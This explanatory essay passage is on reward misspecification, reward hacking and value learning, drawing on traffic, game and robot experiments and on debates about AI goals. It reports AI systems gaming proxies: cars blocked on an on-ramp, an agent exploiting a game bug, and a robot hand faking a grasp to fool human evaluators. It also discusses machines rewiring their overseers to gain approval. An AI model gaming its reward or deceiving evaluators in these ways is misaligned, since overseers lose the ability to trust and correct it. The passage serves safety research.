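Their main theorem gives two conditions under which every incomplete proxy eventually takes people below a chosen level of value, however low, whichever algorithm the machine uses. First, the possible states of the world that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

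Diminishing returns can be enough to meet the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell divide the value of a little more of an attribute by the resources it uses. If this ratio falls towards zero as an attribute in the proxy grows, spending more resources on it adds almost no value, while the losses elsewhere still matter. They also assume that the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and that increasing an attribute always uses more resources. The theorem gives conditions under which Russell's remark about unconstrained variables holds and the extremes are harmful.

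In the table, someone who could see all four attributes would stop the system in the middle or give it a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates of this kind can guarantee improvement if the person keeps rewarding the attributes that matter most at the time, and if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If a machine might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest policy in their model is to switch it off at once.

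They also consider a machine that leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But designers usually omit attributes because they didn't think of them or couldn't measure them, which makes it hard to tell a machine to leave them alone.

### The blocked on-ramp

A reward for average speed, which seems a reasonable proxy for short journeys, can be higher if one car never arrives. Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth is waiting to join from an on-ramp. If it merges, all ten drive at 70 km/h, so the average is 70. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 100 km/h and the average is 900 ÷ 10 = 90.

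Raising the average speed can increase total travel time. Over 10 km, ten cars at 70 km/h take about 86 minutes in total, while nine cars at 100 km/h take 54. Holding the tenth car back therefore saves time overall only if it still arrives within about 32 minutes. Every minute it waits adds to the total, but the average speed stays at 90 km/h however long it is held.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found similar behaviour in a learning system. Most cars in their traffic simulator followed a standard model of human drivers, who go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network set the acceleration of the automated cars, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration gentle. The proxy replaced commute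 time with average speed.

Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on this proxy, average speed. The smaller networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. The larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

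Beyond a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this shift a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

They tried nine proxies across traffic, a simulated pandemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game *River Raid*, and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Five of the proxies led to a lower true reward, four of them through a phase transition. One of the five included the right goals but penalised lane changes too little. Another measured speed only near the merge. The other three either used the wrong measure for a goal, such as speed instead of commute time, or left a goal out, such as limiting political cost in the pandemic task.

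Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic network finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In *River Raid*, longer training on one proxy first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

More capable agents did not always do worse. In another version of *River Raid*, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. However, a few agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game carried on.

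In the glucose task, the "true" objective is open to argument. Pan and colleagues used medical risk as the proxy and cost to a poorer patient as the true objective. They found that larger networks reduced the risk but raised insulin costs by more than they cut hospital costs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used a version of the task in which health was the true objective and the cost of insulin was the proxy. These experiments show what happens when two measures diverge, but the researchers decided which measure represents what people want.

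### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under ordinary conditions. Among human drivers, faster traffic generally means shorter commutes. Cars rarely wait on a ramp indefinitely, so these cases hardly affect the correlation until a learning algorithm produces many of them.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, and it covers only cases where designers would have done better to keep the base policy.

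Based on the definition, one approach is to let the system improve on the base policy but penalise it for moving too far away. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. They divide how common each situation and action is under the new policy by how common it is under the base policy, average this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtract 1.

Suppose the base policy is human driving, and human drivers spend 1 per cent of their time stopped on a ramp. If a new policy raises this to 2 per cent and changes nothing else, its chi-squared divergence from the base policy is about 0.01. If it raises this to 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.82. If the new policy does something that never happens under the base policy, the divergence is infinite.

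With *r* for the correlation between the two rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. If *r* = 0.8, then √(1 − *r*²) is 0.6, and a policy with a proxy gain of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.25 has a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. If further training raises the proxy gain to 0.5 but the divergence to 1, the bound falls to −0.125. The true reward may still be higher than under the base policy, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

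Many systems penalise a policy for straying from a base policy, but the penalty usually compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, so it can miss small changes that add up over time. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy by this measure, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compare the situations that the policies lead to.

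The table gives the size of the penalty each kind of policy received under the true reward, so lower numbers are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2.28 | 12.26 | 72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | 57.38 | 29.57 | 599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, close in actions | 1.29 | 12.29 | 74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, close in situations and actions | 1.15 | 11.17 | 47.6 |
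| Trained on the true reward | 0.93 | 2.65 | 43.4 |

Without a penalty for straying, the traffic policy did 25 times as badly as the simulated human driving it started from. With the stronger kind of penalty, it did about twice as well as that driving, even though it still trained on average speed. Training with this penalty achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about a tenth in the pandemic task.

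A penalty for unusual behaviour also discourages unusual behaviour that is good, as the pandemic result illustrates. A Go program that had to stay close to human play might never have found AlphaGo's Move 37. The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to. Existing practice may provide one in traffic and medicine, but a robot learning a task that nobody has done before has none.

The figures in the table also somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because they come from the best penalty strength for each task. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers can't use the true reward to choose this strength if they don't know it. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still reached some situations that the trusted policy never did. The network that estimated the divergence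 had not trained long enough to penalise these situations properly, and more training greatly reduced the problem.

Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. On five tasks, including the traffic one, their policies did better in the worst case than the earlier method's and remained competitive on the true reward.

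Their method still depends on *r*, which designers can at best estimate. In the resulting objective, the weight on staying close is √(1 − *r*²)/*r*. They settled on an *r* of 0.9 for glucose, which gives a weight of about 0.5, and 0.3 for traffic, which gives about 3.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best *r*. Designers will allow too much straying if they overestimate it and miss possible improvements if they underestimate it.

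The choice of distance matters too. The usual penalty for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities and so grows much more slowly than χ². In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can work well when extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy.

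Suppose one action in a million earns a million points by mistake. A policy that raises that action's frequency to 1 per cent gains about 10,000 points on average. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, so an ordinary penalty based on it would be very small, whereas the χ² divergence is about 100. Kwa and colleagues measured several learned reward models and found that their errors looked light-tailed, but they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and could affect future rewards.

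### When a hackable reward is not hacked

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers every possible pair of policies, including many pairs that would never both arise in training, and it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, because switching from that policy to dishwashing would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A dishwashing robot is very unlikely to learn such a policy in training, so this kind of hackability is no reason to worry about it.

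A simple policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is more worrying. A system might learn it early in training, and its designers might trust the proxy because both rewards had risen together. Further training could then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, as in the later stages of the recommendation example.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest counting only losses above a certain size, or weighting each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it. Weighting would require assumptions, absent from their theorem, about which policies training is likely to reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is similarly limited because it describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely. Real training stops at some point, which may be before or after the best one.

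Researchers need experiments to find out which hackable rewards cause trouble. Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did not lower the true reward, even with the largest networks they tried. The progress reward for the simulated driver CaRL is hackable too, but CaRL rarely hit pedestrians.

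## Does learning from human drivers and human feedback close the gap?

Designers who can't write down everything they want can let a system learn some of it from people. The system can copy human drivers, infer a cost function from the routes people choose, or train on human judgements of its behaviour. These methods narrow the gap, and some of them work better than hand-written rules. But designers still have to interpret the human data to decide what people want. Even a system trained on a correct objective may not pursue it in a new situation.

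### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what people did in recorded situations. It seems to avoid the problem of writing a reward, because drivers who brake gently and give way to ambulances pass on both habits without anyone having to list them.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a neural network at Waymo on about 60 days of expert driving. The network received a bird's-eye picture of the road showing the planned route, traffic lights, speed limits and nearby vehicles. It predicted the expert's path over the next two seconds, and conventional software steered the car along that path.

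In simulation, a network trained only to copy human drivers could handle stop signs and red lights and stay in its lane. But when the researchers put a parked car at the side of the road, the network hit it in about half of 20 tests and sometimes got stuck behind it.

The recordings show how experts drive from the positions they get into themselves. A network trained to copy them makes small errors that take the car into slightly different positions, where its predictions are less reliable and its next error is likely to be larger. Suppose the network has a 1 in 1,000 chance each second of going off course and never recovers. On average, it spends about 5 of its first 100 seconds off course, but about 19 of its first 200. A driver who went off course at the same rate but recovered within a second would be off course for only about 0.1 and 0.2 seconds.

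The network could also learn the wrong cue. Its input included the car's own recent movements, and an expert near a stop sign is usually slowing down already. A network can learn to predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. When that network drives, nothing makes the car start slowing, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the past movements in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues.

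They then added three things to plain copying:

- **Altered recordings.** They moved the car up to half a metre off its recorded position, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back.
- **Penalties.** The network lost points for predicting a path that overlapped another object or left the road. The real recordings contained no collisions, but some of the altered ones did, so the network had examples to learn from.
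- **Less copying.** For a random half of the examples, they switched off the score for matching the expert and kept the penalties.

The full version hit the parked car in about 10 per cent of the tests, some of which started too fast for it to swerve in time. It recovered every time the researchers started it out of position on a curve, which the plain copier never did. It did worse behind a much slower car, where it sometimes tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues used it to drive a real car, but they did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

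On ordinary recordings, the plain copier predicted the experts' paths more closely than the full version did, although it drove much worse. Similarity to human driving is therefore a proxy objective too, and a team that used it to choose between the two networks would have picked the worse driver. The penalties that helped were written by hand, and someone had to choose their weights. Imitation reduced how much the designers had to specify, but they still had to specify that collisions are bad.

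Bansal and colleagues expected merging and other highly interactive situations to need reinforcement learning in simulation. The 2026 self-play experiment described earlier started with reinforcement learning and added recordings of human driving. Half an hour of recordings was more helpful than three hours. A little human data may be enough to teach a car local habits, while trial and error teaches it to deal with its own mistakes, but one test is weak evidence for this.

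### Inferring a cost function from routes

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward or cost function that would explain what people do. A route planner can then use this function for destinations that nobody in the data visited.

A system that learns from human drivers could estimate *w*, the number of extra minutes a driver would accept to avoid a left turn. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and has no left turns, while another takes 26 minutes and has two. Their costs are 30 and 26 + 2*w*. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), the probability that a driver takes a route is proportional to e^(−cost). Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and drivers sometimes take a route with a higher cost, but less often. If 73 per cent of drivers take the 30-minute route, its cost must be lower by 1, which makes *w* 2.5.

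With more features, the algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. It calculates how many miles of each kind of road, and how many turns of each kind, drivers with those weights would accumulate on average. If they would turn left more often than the real drivers, the algorithm increases the penalty for left turns. It keeps adjusting the weights until the totals match. Many patterns of route choice could produce the same totals, so the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no route more than the totals require.

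Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route by expected travel time. The drivers evidently cared about something besides time, and the model had learned part of it.

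*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the same approach on a worldwide road network, with 110 million recorded trips for training. Google's researchers compared the learned costs with a hand-made rule that combined travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The hand-made rule predicted the driver's exact route on 42.8 per cent of trips and the learned costs on 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24 per cent, but the researchers could measure it only in a limited set of cities.

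About half of the predicted routes still differed somewhere from the one the driver took. Some of these differences are harmless, since two drivers with the same destination may reasonably choose different roads.

A better match also doesn't show that the model has found people's preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The hand-made rule sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned model produced the right route by giving the gated stretch a large bonus, but that bonus made up for the map's error and didn't reflect a preference for the road. If someone corrected the map without retraining the model, the bonus could start to attract traffic.

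The trips also came from people who had turn-by-turn navigation switched on. Some presumably took a road because the app suggested it, so their choices partly reflect the app's earlier cost function. Google's researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that do not match what users want, even after they removed poor-quality trips.

### A liking for the view, or a mistake?

Suppose a driver always takes the coast road, which is 15 minutes slower than the motorway. All of these explanations fit:

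| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | What a helpful car would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sea views, even at the cost of 15 minutes | Sensibly | Take the coast road |
| To arrive quickly | Mistakenly, believing that the motorway is slower | Take the motorway |
| To arrive quickly and avoid the sea | Perversely, always picking the worst option | Take the motorway |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Either |

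Even knowing what a person would do in every situation does not establish what they want. If the driver switches to the motorway in fog, for instance, the view looks like the better explanation, but other explanations can still fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the behaviour.

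When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest makes the problem worse because it favours unrealistic explanations. "The driver wants nothing and does these things" and "the driver's only wish is to do exactly these things" both require little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify which mistakes the driver tends to make, and how strongly, so its program is longer.

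Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help us distinguish an explanation from its opposite. We can reverse the driver's wishes in the first row of the table and assume that the driver always chooses the worst option. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and they add hardly anything to the length of the program. But a car that adopted the reversed account would avoid the coast, because in that account the driver dislikes it.

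People nonetheless judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to err. They call these "normative assumptions" and think a machine would need some of them too. Asking the driver is sensible, but it also relies on such an assumption, that people know why they do things and answer honestly.

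The theorem rules out inferring preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. It does not settle how well inference works with a modest added assumption, and the taxi study suggests that even a crude one can be useful. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers mostly choose routes that suit their preferences and that their errors are random. The second assumption would fail if drivers shared a mistake. For example, if most of them had not heard of a new bypass, the algorithm would infer that they disliked it.

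Google's researchers obtained their best results by changing the assumption about planning. Their model weighs all paths for the next ten steps and considers only the best route after that, which they suspect is closer to how people think. The improvement in accuracy was small, and even a larger one would not have proved them right, because a false account of people's wishes and mistakes can predict behaviour as well as the true one. The two accounts lead to different results only when a machine acts on the wishes it has inferred, because it will then leave out whatever it has classed as a mistake.

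### Training on human judgements

People can often recognise good behaviour they can't demonstrate or define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a reward function. Similar methods later became standard in chatbot training.

A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, gives every moment of a clip a score. If the scores add up to *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

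e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

Training adjusts the scores to make the person's answers as likely as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn a high score, and the person judges new clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time. A lead of 2 points then gives a predicted preference of 84 per cent instead of 88. Even an enormous lead gives only 95 per cent, so one mistaken answer cannot distort the scores much.

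A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons of its behavior, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the result as much less elegant. In the driving game *Enduro*, where the usual aim is to overtake other cars, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay almost exactly level with them for much of the time.

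The same post describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw a flat image and could not judge depth, so they approved of what looked like a grasp. The reward model learned to predict their approval, and the agent learned to produce the image. Every part of the training worked, but the designers wanted a grasp and had specified human approval of a picture. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

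A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons of clips at the start of training, some agents in the table-tennis game *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. If people had kept comparing new clips during training, they could have marked the rallies down.

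These two failures need different remedies. More comparisons help with the rallies, because anyone can see that they are pointless, but would have reinforced the false grasp, because evaluators who could not judge depth would have kept approving it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore seems right to treat a reward inferred from people's choices as one more proxy for a true reward that, in its model, is too complex to write down.

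### Treating a written reward as evidence

The reward functions that designers write are another source of information about what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its written reward as evidence of the designer's intention, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If two possible intentions call for the same behaviour there, the written reward fits both equally well.

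The ambulance road shows how this would work. With *w* = 10, the motorway originally cost 35 and the ambulance road 51. The designers had included no charge for using an ambulance road, but the car would have taken the motorway even with a charge of 50, so the missing charge doesn't show that they would accept the car using the ambulance road. When the hospital rebuilds its entrance, the ambulance road's cost falls to 31, and a planner that minimises the cost function as written takes it. A cautious planner that treats charges of 0 and 50 as both plausible compares the worst cases, 81 for the ambulance road and 35 for the motorway, and stays on the motorway.

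Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map contained only grass, dirt and a target, but the test maps also had lava, which the written reward did not penalise. The robot considered many reward functions that would have led to the same behaviour on the training map, and planned for the worst of them. It avoided the lava far more often than a robot that followed the written reward literally.

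In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and instead received 50 numbers from its sensors for each cell. It still usually avoided the lava when the reward depended directly on those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A car would have the same problem if its map recorded the ambulance road as an ordinary street.

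The method makes a robot wary of everything new, including things its designer would like, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that a robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask. They also had to supply a set of possible rewards that included something close to the true one, and a simple account of how designers make mistakes. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect, the method still needs assumptions about human error, though now about designers' errors rather than drivers'.

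### Is learning from fixed data safe?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who imagined the fleet of cars that got rid of its passengers, argue that the type of learning matters more than the source of the objective. They claim to prove that learning from a fixed set of data can lead only to agnostic misalignment, a later side effect, and not to strategic misalignment, in which the learner changes the world while it is optimising. They call such learning safe in that sense.

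The proof models training as a small world in which each step presents a random example from the data. The learner gives an answer, which has no effect on which example comes next. A verifier then checks whether the sequence of examples is acceptable to people. Because the verifier receives only the examples and not the answers, its result is the same whatever the learner does.

This shows that a learner cannot tamper with fixed recordings. It shows very little about the resulting policy, because a network that answered "accelerate" to every picture of a pedestrian would be equally unable to tamper with them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that an agnostic learner can cause a catastrophe, but attribute this to misuse or to the unpredictable effects of any technology. Waymo's plain copier drove into parked cars after learning from fixed recordings it could not influence, and neither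 explanation fits that case very well.

Training data may also stay fixed for only one round. If a navigation app recommends a road, drivers take it, and the app's next model trains on their trips, the app has influenced its own training data, even though each round of training meets the definition.

For reinforcement learning, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend training in a simulator and having people inspect the results. If inspectors watch about 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 is bad. To be as confident that fewer than one in a million is bad, they would need to watch about 3 million. The calculation applies only to the simulated world, and it assumes that people can recognise a bad run, which they could not do with the robot hand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a similar worry about a chatbot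 that makes its users happier by making them less intelligent, which an observer might never notice.

The distinction still helps locate risk in a system that learns in stages. While a reward model is being fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, it can't influence the people who made them. Influence becomes possible once an agent starts acting to raise the score, and the robot could raise its score by changing what the evaluators saw.

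### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even if one of these methods produced a perfect reward function, a system trained on it could still learn to pursue something else that had always gone together with high reward in training. This is goal misgeneralisation, as in the earlier example of the agent that followed the wrong guide past the coloured spheres.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted the agent to do. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the enemies and jumped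 the gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, shows an agent stuck jumping against the wall with the coin visible behind it.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level, so the reward did not favor either one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to go right because that was easier. The Waymo network that could predict a stop from the car's slowing had a similar fault, since slowing and stop signs occurred together in its recordings.

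More varied training helped here, though a more accurate reward would not have. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variety. In one maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The agent had no way to tell from its training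 whether the colour or the shape mattered, and the researchers would have had to think of that question beforehand to design training that settled it.

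## Is it enough that a machine understands what we want?

The agent in the maze had no information about people, so it could not infer whether its designers cared about the line's colour or its shape. A machine trained on a great deal of text about people could make a good guess, but it might not act on it. Writers on AI were arguing about whether it would long before any machine could make such a guess.

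### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) suggested building fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy.

Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because its recogniser might count them as smiles. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called it contradictory to assume that the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

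A machine can distinguish two things without having learned which of them its designers would accept. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, notes that many concepts fit any set of labelled examples. For example, there are 512 possible 3 by 3 pictures made of black or white pixels, and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels 500 of the pictures, each of the other 12 could still go in either group, so 2¹², or 4,096, ways of sorting the whole set agree with every label. Which one the learner arrives at depends on its built-in biases. With real photographs, the labels leave far more possibilities open, and nobody in 2001 would have thought to label a microscopic smiley.

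Better recognition would help with this problem, since a learner with more knowledge of people needs fewer labels, but it would not address Yudkowsky's other objection. Even a recogniser that classified every human expression as Hibbard does would give the highest score to a machine that fixed people's faces in a permanent smile.

Hibbard later accepted something close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he wrote that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, but he still rejected the smiley-face objection. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a version of that objection, in which the machine makes easily made puppets that imitate happy people, and credits Hibbard with admitting that flaw. The flaw he actually admitted is different and more damaging to his plan, because a machine could recognise happiness perfectly and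 still change people to get more of it.

### The nanny and the genie

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore defends a more general version of Hibbard's reply. He argues mainly against a scenario from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip.

Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know how its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short. If its programmers protest that they never meant anything like the dopamine drip, that is strong evidence that it has made a mistake. To carry on, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore adds that a machine with this habit would have ignored evidence throughout its development, and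 so would never have become superintelligent.

A commenter on Loosemore's essay gives the usual reply. Suppose programmers write a definition of benevolence, called B001, and build a machine to maximise it. The machine may discover that people mean something else by benevolence, but that is a fact about people, and B001 gives the machine no reason to act on it.

A route planner that minimises travel time to the airport could predict that taking the ambulance road will horrify its passenger, and still take it. The planner has made no mistake in its reasoning, so reminding it that it can make mistakes would not change its choice.

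Loosemore's argument is stronger if the machine's objective includes interpreting what people say. A machine built to do what its instructions mean would behave better as its understanding improved, and the protest about the drip would count directly against the plan. Loosemore also proposes code that consults the programmers whenever a plan may conflict with their intentions. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea and objected that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why the machine would not first check whether they approved of the rewiring.

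Both can be right, about different designs. A machine that needs approval before every action must also get approval before rewiring its programmers, but one that earns points for approval can earn them by rewiring the programmers to approve.

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, addressed the proposal to build a machine that does what people mean. He compared a superintelligence to a genie that knows what its master meant by a wish but does not care. His main argument was that programmers have to build the first, less capable version of the machine before a superintelligence exists to advise them. They could tell it to adopt human values once it understood them, but they would have to write that instruction in code, including a test of what counts as human values. If the test is slightly wrong, the machine can later see the error and still have no reason to correct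 it.

Soares draws a comparison with evolution. People learned that sex evolved for reproduction, but they did not conclude that contraception was wrong. They understood the process that made them without taking reproduction as their own goal.

Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text early in training, before developers train them to behave in those ways, and this weakens the comparison between modern training and evolution. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that evolution could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently people had no such concept. Carlsmith accepts that a system can have concepts like honesty without being motivated by them, but he thinks having them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives, which seems right.

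### How much a wish leaves out

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes someone whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that is not an AI but resets time with a probability that depends on the outcome. They use a photograph to identify the mother to the device, and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air.

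The owner could forbid explosions, but then the woman being rescued might fall from a window and break her neck. A rescue that left her badly burned or terrified would also be worse than an ordinary one, and the owner would need to say how much worse. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

This conclusion depends on how often the pump resets rescues. Suppose that, without the pump, a normal rescue is 1,000 times as likely as an explosion. If the pump resets 90 per cent of rescues and 10 per cent of explosions, the final odds are 1,000 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, or about 111 to 1 in favour of a rescue. If it resets all but one in a million rescues and still resets 10 per cent of explosions, the odds become 0.001 to 0.9, or 900 to 1 in favour of an explosion. Both pumps make an explosion more likely relative to a rescue, but only the second is likely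 to kill her.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story because people were citing it as a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values. He says his point was that those values are complex, which matters for what designers have to get a machine to *want*. He never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people want.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* divides this idea into three claims:

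- **Intrinsic complexity.** What people value consists of many separate facts. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake includes knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and adventure, and none of these seems to be merely a means to another.
- **Incompressibility.** No short rule produces all of these facts.
- **Fragility.** Losing a small part of the description can destroy most of the value. If a full description took 1,000 bytes, a machine with 950 of them might create a world with every feature of a good life except anyone conscious to enjoy it.

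Arbital supports the second claim partly by counting. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so only about one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes. That figure applies to strings picked at random, whereas human values came from evolution and culture, which may have left more pattern in them. The long record of failed attempts to reduce values to one principle is therefore better evidence. The third claim is also mainly about a machine that optimises very hard, like the stronger pump.

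Arbital contrasts values with factual reasoning, which it says has a simple core. A learner that answers enough factual questions correctly may pick up general principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that fit the evidence, and then succeed on quite different questions. If values have no such core, good answers to a hundred moral questions are weaker evidence that the learner will answer the next one well. Arbital suggests being suspicious of a machine whose moral answers are surprisingly good, because it may have learned to give whatever answers win its programmers' trust.

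### Where the two sides agree

Kaj Sotala had argued on MIRI's side of this dispute but came to think that Loosemore had an important point, as he explains in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*. He imagines programmers testing a machine with increasingly open-ended requests. It puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights, writes a sonnet and discusses whether "a spring day" would scan. Each request depends on context that the programmer leaves unstated. A machine that interpreted "make people happy" as "put them on drips" would probably have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block.

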